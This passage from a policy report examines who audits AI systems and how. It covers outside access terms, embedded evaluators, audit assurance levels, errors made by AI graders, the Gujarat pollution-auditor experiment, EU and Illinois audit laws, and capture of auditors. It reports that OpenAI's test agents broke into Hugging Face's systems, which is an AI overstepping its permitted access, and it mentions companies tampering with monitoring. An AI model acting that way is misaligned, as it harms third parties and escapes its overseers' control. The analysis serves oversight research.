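Attackers might pose as researchers to gain the protection of a safe harbour. This risk is manageable for lawsuits, because a court can look at what someone did with a flaw after finding it. Account suspensions are harder, because the company has to decide while the queries are arriving, and a researcher's request for dangerous instructions looks just like an attacker's. Approving researchers in advance would help, but it would favour those at established institutions. A safe harbour also doesn't give researchers any new information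 about the system, so testers who can see only its outputs would still be limited to those.

### The terms of an invited review

A company can also invite outsiders in and set the terms itself. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in detail.

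The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and could address only seven agreed questions. OpenAI chose the period they investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week of that period. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had and what they did. The investigators could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

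They also could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it either. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms.

Goyal and colleagues cite these terms as evidence that an auditor's authority is still unresolved. Other critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. They also argued that investigators who need the company's goodwill to be invited back cannot be fully independent.

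The investigators themselves describe the redactions more favourably. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what their report notes. They worked with the company on wording to describe what was missing. Their private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited them to 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased some of the others.

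OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and increased the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300. METR said this set "an excellent precedent" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

But Wijk and colleagues also admit to feeling some pressure, because they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They write that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. The limits on scope were probably a bigger problem than the redactions, because readers can allow for a marked gap but learn nothing about questions the investigators could not pursue.

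### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

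Embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This access, which outsiders lack, could let them notice a problem that nobody had thought to include in a list of agreed questions. Anthropic concedes in the same announcement that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

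EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had company equipment and a workspace at Anthropic by October. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to provide evaluators, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

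METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

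METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the cut material. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is considerably better than an unmarked deletion, but outsiders still cannot check the reasoning and have to trust METR's judgement. The OpenAI investigators had far narrower access but could publish most of what mattered to their conclusions. A company may be willing to show an evaluator more if it knows that less will be published.

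SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is not independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies. The objection about authority is especially strong and exposes the weakness in Amodei's comparison with bank regulation, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator, whereas Anthropic agreed to METR's access voluntarily. Embedded evaluators may still find a great deal, but their access is least secure when a company has something serious to hide.

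### Why companies refuse, and the replies

Companies that limit access usually cite trade secrets, privacy or security, and all three concerns can be genuine. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use even ordinary queries to extract training data, or to train a rival model on the answers. Logs may contain private conversations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of the company's training and computing resources are commercially sensitive.

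The trade-secret argument is much stronger for some kinds of access than for others. A competitor could learn a great deal from a model's weights, but almost nothing about its design from a table showing how many men and women an employer's tool selected. An auditor that needs to inspect the system itself can work at the company's offices on the company's computers, as the OpenAI investigators did.

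Alternatively, the auditor can write the analysis and let the company run it, so that only the results leave the company. The auditor then needs some assurance that the company ran it on the right model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) presents a cryptographic method for this. The company commits in advance to a model and dataset, and later proves, without revealing either, that the result came from them. The method adds to the cost of an audit, and the auditor still has to know that the committed model is the one customers use.

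Privacy can be a good reason to remove names or to make auditors work in a secure room, but companies sometimes claim that it rules out access altogether. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with the help of volunteers, citing its privacy commitments to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Samuel Levine, a senior FTC official at the time, replied that the commitments did not prevent the company from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

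Security may justify the strictest limits on access. A published list of ways to defeat a model's safeguards could help attackers before the developer fixes the weaknesses, and each additional person with access to the weights gives thieves another target. But these risks mainly justify controlling who sees the evidence and when the public sees it. A company could give a regulator the unredacted report under a duty of confidentiality, and the regulator could decide which redactions security requires. Europe already has a similar arrangement for platform data, in which the regulator rules on a platform's objections.

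## Who has the skill and money to audit AI

Even with full access to a hiring tool, an auditor needs technical skill and knowledge of recruitment and the law. An auditor who knows nothing about recruitment may mistake a sensible preference for a fault, and one who knows nothing about the law may collect evidence that a court won't accept. Rejected applicants may know of problems the experts have missed, such as interview software that cuts off people who stammer.

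| Expertise | Question it helps to answer about a hiring tool | Who tends to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical testing | Does the score change if only the applicant's sex changes? | AI testing organisations, university researchers, some newsrooms |
| Knowledge of the setting | Does the score measure anything the job requires? | Recruiters, workplace psychologists, labour agencies |
| Legal proof | Which records would show that the employer broke the law? | Regulators, audit offices, lawyers |
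| Experience of the system | What went wrong, and for whom? | Applicants, unions, advice charities |

Few organisations have all of these skills. A union may hear from dozens of members rejected by the same software but have nobody who can test it.

### What auditors reported in 2022

For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) carried out the first broad survey of people who audit AI. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations, received 152 responses to a questionnaire and interviewed leading figures in the field. Only 56 respondents had worked on an audit.

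These auditors mostly did technical testing. More than three-quarters said they assessed a system's accuracy and fairness, but only about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal a decision. Of 46 auditors, 19 said it was critical to involve the people most at risk, yet only two supplied documents showing that they had done so. Confidentiality agreements with clients may have prevented some of the others from sharing theirs.

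Auditors reported that the two biggest barriers were cost and companies not wanting an audit, in some cases because their lawyers preferred not to have evidence of discrimination on file.

The survey predates ChatGPT, and its coverage is incomplete. Ninety respondents were in the United States, while Africa, Asia and South America had one auditor each. Costanza-Chock and colleagues also focused on professional auditors and did not systematically include audits that communities run themselves, so they may have understated how much affected people take part.

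### Taking part without being in charge

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked at Africa, which the earlier survey had mostly missed. They drew on more than 200 sources to select twelve African projects that evaluated AI between November 2022 and December 2025. Three researchers classified each project separately and then settled their disagreements.

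The PAAI framework covers power, access, adequacy and independence in AI evaluation. Power is control over an evaluation, which includes both the authority to design the tests and control of the computers, data, money and model access needed to run them. Access refers to the terms on which evaluators can use those resources, and adequacy to whether the resources are good enough. Independence is whether the evaluators could carry on without anyone's permission.

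| Who designs the tests | Who controls the resources | Name for the arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others | Others | Extractive collaboration | Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study designed and run in Barcelona |
| The evaluator | Others | Dependent innovation | The African research community Masakhane wrote a language test and ran it with free credits from OpenAI |
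| The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Constrained independence | South African universities tested language models on their own computers and paid cloud services |
| Others | The evaluator | Execution without design | The EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, ran cybersecurity tests that others had designed |

African teams that designed their own tests but relied on other people's resources had partial independence at most. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

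Only two projects reached a high level of independence. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied speech recognition, and the South African universities studied the sentiment of tweets. Both worked with models they had trained or adapted themselves, so neither shows that an African group can independently check a company's product.

Computing power was not always the main obstacle. Sunbird needed only about 20 hours on high-end processors, and the Barcelona researchers used a single ordinary graphics card. According to Adan and colleagues, the hospitals that supplied the scans lacked the specialists and authority to evaluate the model.

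An international network of government AI institutes has conducted three joint tests. Singapore and the United Kingdom helped to lead all three and ran the models. For the third test, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform. There is no record of Canada, a rich country, running a model in these exercises either, so national wealth alone can't explain which countries run the models.

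The published reports don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role, and may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. But if the division of work leaves Kenya unable to rerun its fraud tests, the country has to rely on another to find out whether the next version of a model is any safer.

### What a well-funded public tester has

The UK's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. It has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to its home page. In a 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, it described itself as the world's largest and best-funded team working on the risks of advanced AI.

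The government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over three years, this would add £40 million a year to the institute's funding, an increase of about 60 percent.

Large budgets matter because a cheap test can make a model look safer than it is. A model that fails to break into a computer network with little computing power may succeed with more. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports a UK institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

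However, the institute spends its money on research and grants as well as tests, and it concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Its job does not include investigating a biased hiring tool or a faulty welfare score. New York City's planned office for overseeing the city's own algorithms, which is closer to that kind of work, had a budget for six positions.

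### The argument for private auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that governments should not do most of the auditing of advanced AI. Most governments have trouble hiring and keeping enough experts, and models change faster than public agencies can adapt. The paper instead proposes a system roughly like financial auditing, in which private auditors, including non-profit groups, would examine the companies, while public authorities would set minimum standards, decide who may audit and punish negligent auditors.

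They also argue that governments already regulate AI, enforce the law and make national security policy, so giving the auditing to someone else would keep any single institution from having too much power over AI.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because some audits are much more thorough than others. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. The costs below are Brundage and colleagues' own rough estimates.

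| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Spend weeks or a few months querying several versions of a model and reading a limited set of internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months repeating some of the company's tests, interviewing staff and checking that the tested model is the one in use | Faults in areas they did not sample, hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
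| AAL-3, high | Monitor the company for years with full access to its models and records | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Monitor continuously, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

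For example, after three weeks, an AAL-1 auditor might report no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The company could still have a more capable model that it never mentioned. At AAL-3, auditors would follow every major training run, so the company would find it much harder to hide one.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that only AAL-1, the lowest level, was achievable immediately. They thought AAL-2 might be ready by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 by early 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

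Real audits may not fit these levels neatly. The outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents in 2026 read internal transcripts but could not query the main model, which even an AAL-1 auditor should be able to do.

The prices would exclude most campaign groups. A group with $2 million a year could pay for three to six AAL-1 audits if it spent money on nothing else. The scheme also covers only companies that develop the most advanced models, not those that just use them. Even an AAL-4 audit of a developer would not show whether an employer was using the developer's model to reject too many women.

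### Would private auditors do better than governments?

Private auditors have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as governments. The UK institute is part of a government department and has still hired senior people from the leading companies. Brundage and colleagues themselves cite British and American government tests that found safety problems, which developers then fixed before releasing their models.

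Most governments don't have a £66 million institute, so the British case doesn't refute the general point about capacity. But it suggests that the difficulty is largely pay and hiring rules, which a government can change. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body to supervise the private auditors, partly because it could pay more than a government agency, though a government could give a public auditor the same freedom over pay.

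Public officials also need skill to supervise private auditors. New York City's hiring law already relies on private auditors under public supervision, and the city's consumer agency found far fewer problems in the published audits than the State Comptroller's staff did.

Private auditors cannot compel a company to hand over records, and Stein and colleagues would leave safety tests inside advanced models to public bodies. Brundage and colleagues partly agree, accepting that AAL-4 audits would probably need government involvement.

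Several of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that could get the auditing work, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. That is no reason to dismiss the proposal, and the co-authors do not all endorse every claim in it. But their case against government auditors rests mainly on the general difficulty of public hiring and on precedents from other industries. A comparison of public and private auditors at the same companies would be stronger evidence.

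Paying clients may also ignore some harms. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that the EU needs audits by researchers and civil society as well as those the law requires. A company is unlikely to hire someone to look for a form of discrimination it has never considered, but a campaign group may start from a complaint about it.

### The shortage of experts without ties

Many specialists in advanced AI own shares in the companies that make it. Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding them all would leave too few auditors. They suggest that a lead auditor should not directly own shares in the audited company, and that everyone else on the team should declare any they own. Someone who had recently left an AI company could still do a narrow technical task under a lead auditor with no such tie.

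Public bodies have a similar problem. The UK institute's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and some of its research leaders also came from the big laboratories. Their experience helps them find faults, but staff moving between auditors and companies can weaken an audit.

Brundage and colleagues also propose training academics, including graduate students, to work as auditors. Many people at universities have the technical skills and don't work for AI companies. Some of the work, such as the students' search for New York's hiring audits, needs little training, but judging the quality of those audits took far more expertise. Academics may still depend on the companies for free access to models and computing power.

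### Using AI to do the auditing

AI can do much of the repetitive work in an audit. At ten seconds per image, a person would need about 56 hours to classify 20,000 images, which a small group could manage. Software made the *New York Times*'s count of 525,000 Grok images practical, since the same work by hand would have taken about 1,460 hours, or more than 36 working weeks.

Free or cheaper tools also help. The UK institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, and Masakhane made a smaller version of one of its language tests so others could run it more cheaply. But a smaller test covers less, and saving money on computing can lead to the underestimates the institute warned about.

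An AI model can also grade another model's answers, but it may grade them badly. In the third international joint test, AI graders disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 41 percent of answers, depending on which model did the grading. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most risk categories.

Adan and colleagues point out that India had no institute in the network and Kenya had not run the models, so the graders did worst in the languages of people with little control over the test. The previous joint test fits this pattern less well. Its graders disagreed with humans most often about Japanese, at 18.9 percent, although Japan had helped lead that test and had run models itself.

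Such errors can greatly distort a result when the harm is rare. Let *h* be the true share of harmful answers, *m* the share of harmful answers that the grader misses, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The share it reports as harmful is

*h* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*) × *f*.

Suppose 5 percent of a chatbot's answers are harmful in both English and Kiswahili. If the grader mislabels 5 percent of both harmful and harmless answers in English, and 15 percent of both in Kiswahili, it will label 9.5 percent of the English answers and 18.5 percent of the Kiswahili answers as harmful. The chatbot would seem nearly twice as dangerous in Kiswahili only because the grader makes more errors in that language.

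Auditors can correct for this if people check a random sample of the grades. Rearranging the formula gives

*h* = (reported share − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*).

The correction needs accurate error rates. If human checkers estimated *f* for Kiswahili at 13 percent when it was really 15, the estimate of *h* would be 7.6 percent, about 50 percent higher than the true figure. A group using an AI grader therefore still needs enough people who read Kiswahili well and can recognise a harmful answer.

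### Relying on the audited company's own model

Small groups often get access to AI from the companies they want to examine. Masakhane's team used free credits from OpenAI to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and several co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team still published its results, and nothing suggests that OpenAI interfered. But OpenAI could have ended the access, and none of the credit programmes Adan and colleagues reviewed offers long-term access that renews automatically.

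The company may also see the test questions when an auditor sends them to its model. If it then trains the model on them, the next audit will measure how well the model learned those questions. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent.

Grading the answers of a company's model with that same model can also miss errors, because the grader may have the same faults. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 100 answers. If a grader built on the same model has the fault behind 60 of them, it will find at most 40. Running the grader again would probably not reveal the other 60.

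A rival company's model might catch more of these mistakes, though models from different companies can also share faults. An openly available model run on the auditor's own computer would also keep the questions private and could not change without warning. Either way, people would need to check some of the answers the grader passed as well as those it flagged. This is fairly cheap when anyone can see whether a picture shows a person in a bikini, but much more expensive when only a doctor can tell whether advice was dangerous.

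## Who picks and pays the auditor, and how oversight is captured

An auditor with enough skill and access may still have a reason to keep quiet, because the company under audit often chooses and pays the auditor. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrialised state in western India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

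In 1996 a court ordered yearly audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose the certificate for filing a false report.

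Factories chose their own auditors and negotiated the price. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, or roughly $480, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and barely looked at them.

### Four reforms tested as one package

The experiment covered 473 factories. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules, which made four changes:

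1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced repeat measurements, or backchecks, of a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

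Late in the second year the colleges also backchecked some factories under the old rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen. They found 56 percent of readings within the legal limit, whereas the auditors had reported about 85 percent, so the auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings.

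Under the old rules, auditors reported dust levels between 75 and 100 percent of the limit in the smoke of 73 percent of factories. Backchecks found only 19 percent of factories in that range, so the auditors had evidently made up many of the numbers. If factories had been cleaning up only as much as they had to, or if a captured regulator had set the limit to suit them, the backchecks would have shown the same cluster just below the limit.

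Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the factories under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories under both sets of rules. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. One of the pollutants was biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen the waste takes out of the water. For that pollutant, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30 itself.

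Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator ordered or threatened closure in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a factory was up to 50 percent over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

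The average also depends on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 0.5 percent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.14 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine because the same factories had polluted heavily before.

The reform cost a tentatively estimated $1,300 per factory and brought an estimated $7,300 in benefits. The cost estimate leaves out part of what factories spent on cleaning up, and the benefit estimate rests on strong assumptions about the value of cleaner air and water, so both figures are much less certain than the fall in false reports.

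### Which reform did the work?

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered, because every factory under the new rules got the whole package. There is weaker evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had an effect. When that pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the factories under the new rules, relative to the others. The start date wasn't chosen at random, so something else could have changed at the same time, but the timing is consistent with an effect of the bonus.

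Duflo and colleagues also explain why single reforms might fail. An auditor who gets higher pay but no backchecks can take the money and still skip the readings. If factories keep choosing their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some backchecks. Random assignment without a fixed fee may leave the auditor too little money to do the work. This reasoning is sensible, but it also means that the experiment's results aren't evidence for a law that copies only one of the four reforms.

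More frequent inspections had less effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a separate report on the project, gives preliminary results from a second trial that roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four a year. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The two trials are too imprecise to show that better audits work better than extra inspections, but they suggest that a regulator should check whether its information is reliable before collecting more.

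### The rules for AI auditors

Two recent laws require audits that cover AI. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to commission a yearly audit, which includes the algorithms that recommend posts and videos. Illinois's SB 315 will require a yearly audit of large developers of the most advanced AI models from January 2028. California and New York have similar safety laws, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

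The European entries in the table are based on Article 37 of the Act, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces. The Illinois entries are based on law firms' accounts, mainly McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

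| | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who sees or checks the auditor's work | Who can drop the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory, at a negotiated price | The regulator, which barely looked | The factory, which had to change auditor after three years |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, by lottery | A central pool, at a fixed rate | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20 percent of readings | Not the factory |
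| EU Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform, but the fee can't depend on the result | The European Commission and a national regulator, which receive the report | The platform, which must change auditor after ten years |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, but the fee can't depend on the result | The public, which gets a high-level summary | The developer, which hires an auditor each year |

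Under both AI laws, the company selects and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old rules. New York City's hiring law also lets employers choose the auditor.

Both laws add safeguards. Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must also hand over all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. The auditor's report must describe any failure to comply (DLA Piper, 2026), so a developer can't lawfully commission a report that leaves out its failures to comply.

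The Counter Extremism Project's *Proposed Digital Services Act Recommendations for strengthening auditing regime* (2021) warned that an auditor might go easy on a platform to protect a consulting contract. Under the EU's final Digital Services Act, an auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the year after it.

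### Why a fixed fee may not be enough

Even when result-based fees are banned, a company can respond to a critical report by hiring a different auditor the next year. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor an expected $400,000 (0.4 × $1 million). With a 20 percent chance of a backcheck that would expose a false report, the penalty for lying would have to exceed $2 million to make honesty the better financial choice.

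A large accounting firm might behave better than this, because a scandal with one client could drive away many others. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can matter more in a market with few auditors, but say recent American history gives little reason to rely on it. There are also few AI developers, so losing one as a client could ruin a small specialist auditor.

Another weakness of the European system is that platforms help set the standard they are audited against. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. If the auditor finds that the platform met its benchmarks but has remarks about the benchmarks themselves, the verdict should be "positive with comments".

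For example, a platform might aim to review reports of dangerous content within three days. An auditor who thinks one day would be safer could say so, but the verdict would still be positive if the platform had met its own target and the law set no other. The platform can't dictate the auditor's methods, and the Commission can reach its own view of what the law requires. Even so, a reader who sees only the verdict could easily think the platform performed well when it had only met a weak target.

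The platform also has to check the auditor's independence before signing the contract. This is a reasonable first step, since the platform knows what other services it has bought from the auditor. A regulator would be a better judge of whether those services create a conflict of interest, because it has no stake in the contract.

### Lessons from other kinds of audit

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audits in finance, health care, food safety and other fields to draw lessons for AI auditing. It concludes that an audit can be little better than the company examining itself if the company selects and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and has no duty to act on the result.

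Raji and colleagues draw their evidence on choice and payment from several industries. Car owners who can choose where to take an emissions test tend to avoid stations that have failed their cars, which rewards lenient stations. Stations that could sell drivers other services were also more likely to pass cars that should have failed. Raji and colleagues also cite the Gujarat experiment, but they attribute its result to payment from a common pool, which was only one of the four changes.

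Familiarity can weaken an audit even if no money changes hands. A study of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that auditors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. The evidence for rotating auditors regularly is mixed, because an auditor who leaves takes knowledge of the company along. A new auditor may need months just to understand how a large platform stores and uses its data. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where learning about a client is expensive, a regulator could assign auditors for several years at a time.

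Raji and colleagues want a public or non-profit oversight board to set standards for AI auditors, discipline bad ones and decide whether they must rotate. They think this board or a regulator should choose the auditors, or that a central fund should pay them. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting fraud to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. One study found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than auditors it could not, who were mostly abroad. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, so this suggests that inspections help even under that arrangement. The evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, because auditors abroad also differ in other ways.

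Audit quality also depends on training and shared standards. Food inspectors who examined the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. Among the schemes Raji and colleagues surveyed, every one in which the company selects and pays the auditor has a body that accredits auditors. The researchers favour accreditation for AI auditors over a state licence, because licensing can reduce the supply of auditors and the evidence that it improves quality is mixed.

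Illinois has almost no existing system of AI auditing to build on. Its law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and have expertise in the safety of advanced models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that does not exist. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. The comparison is less reassuring because AI auditors have no inspector like the one Congress created for financial auditors.

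Raji and colleagues also recommend a public register of audit results, at least in summary, so that a company can't commission an audit and hide the results. They would let companies keep some details confidential, and they note that the accounting board keeps certain criticisms of an audit firm private if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. This gives firms a good reason to act quickly, but it also keeps the public uninformed for a while.

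*Outsider Oversight* mainly covers the United States and draws on selected evidence from many fields. Raji and colleagues also warn that the reforms may depend on each other. An independent auditor may find nothing without access, and even full access may not help if the auditor isn't independent enough to report problems.

### Paying auditors for what they catch

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses game theory to show how oversight can fail even when a government pays auditors a bounty for each fault they find.

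In one model, an auditor chooses whether to invest in good tools and staff. AI companies see this choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. A good auditor catches 60 percent of unsafe companies and earns 1 unit less than a weak one, which catches none. The government can't tell good auditors from weak ones in advance.

Suppose auditors earn a bounty only when they find a problem, and companies behave safely only when they face a good auditor. A good auditor then finds nothing wrong, earns no bounty and loses what it invested in auditing well. Auditors stop investing, and companies learn that they can be unsafe.

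Bova et al. propose paying every auditor and taking the money back from any who miss a fault they should have caught. The table shows what an auditor gains or loses under each scheme if the government offers 1.2 units per company.

| | Good auditor, safe company | Weak auditor, unsafe company |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each fault caught | −1 | 0 |
| Payment to all, returned after a missed fault | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 |

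The second scheme works here as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of good auditing. It rewards auditors for deterring misconduct, which a bounty can't do because there is no misconduct to catch when deterrence succeeds.

The bounty in this example is also rather small. Even if every company were always unsafe, a good auditor would lose 0.28 (0.6 × 1.2 − 1). A bounty above 1.67 would make good auditing pay in that case, but not once companies started to respond to the auditor, so the argument doesn't depend on the size of the bounty.

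It depends on companies knowing how good their auditor is, and on the government later finding faults the auditor missed. If the government can't do that, a weak auditor keeps the money. The second scheme also fails if companies stay unsafe whatever the auditor does, because even a good auditor misses some faults and has to return payments. Bova et al. add that stricter auditing can needlessly slow companies down where the risk is low. They also find that the payments help less when there are only about ten AI companies, which is closer to the real number developing advanced AI than the 50 in their main model.

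The model uses no data from real auditors, but the Gujarat reform resembles the second scheme. Auditors there received a fee whether or not they found a violation, and earned less if backchecks contradicted their findings. Backchecks could work better for software than for factory emissions, because backcheckers can repeat the same test months later on an exact copy of an AI model. The developer would have to keep that copy, along with any instructions and settings that affect its answers.

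### Companies that choose what outsiders see

Fees are only one way to influence an auditor. People often suspect other kinds of influence on too little evidence, so distinguishing documented influence from ties is useful. Influence is documented if someone can show that a company changed what an outsider examined, found or published. A tie, such as a donation or a former job, is a good reason to look more closely but doesn't show that anything went wrong.

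Some of the clearest documented cases of capture involve companies controlling auditors' access. Raji and colleagues describe an audit of Pymetrics, a company that sells hiring software, in which Pymetrics helped frame the questions. Another hiring company, HireVue, controlled the scope of an audit by the consulting firm ORCAA. ORCAA reviewed the documents for just one of HireVue's assessments of job candidates and did not independently test the company's data or models. HireVue also handled the publicity and required people to sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the results.

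In both cases the company influenced what the auditors examined. That doesn't prove the auditors wrote anything false, but a narrow audit can be accurate about the few things it covers and still mislead a customer who assumes it covered the whole product. METR and Redwood Research were also limited to agreed questions at OpenAI, which raises the same problem, though those investigators published the limits.

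A company can also put legal pressure on outsiders it did not choose. Facebook sent New York University researchers a legal demand to stop studying its advertising, and the German group AlgorithmWatch faced legal threats over its study of Instagram. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, subpoenaed civil society groups that had scrutinised it. Such actions can change which studies happen. This effect is harder to see than edits to a report, because a group that drops a project for fear of a lawsuit may never announce it.

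### Funding, jobs and consultations

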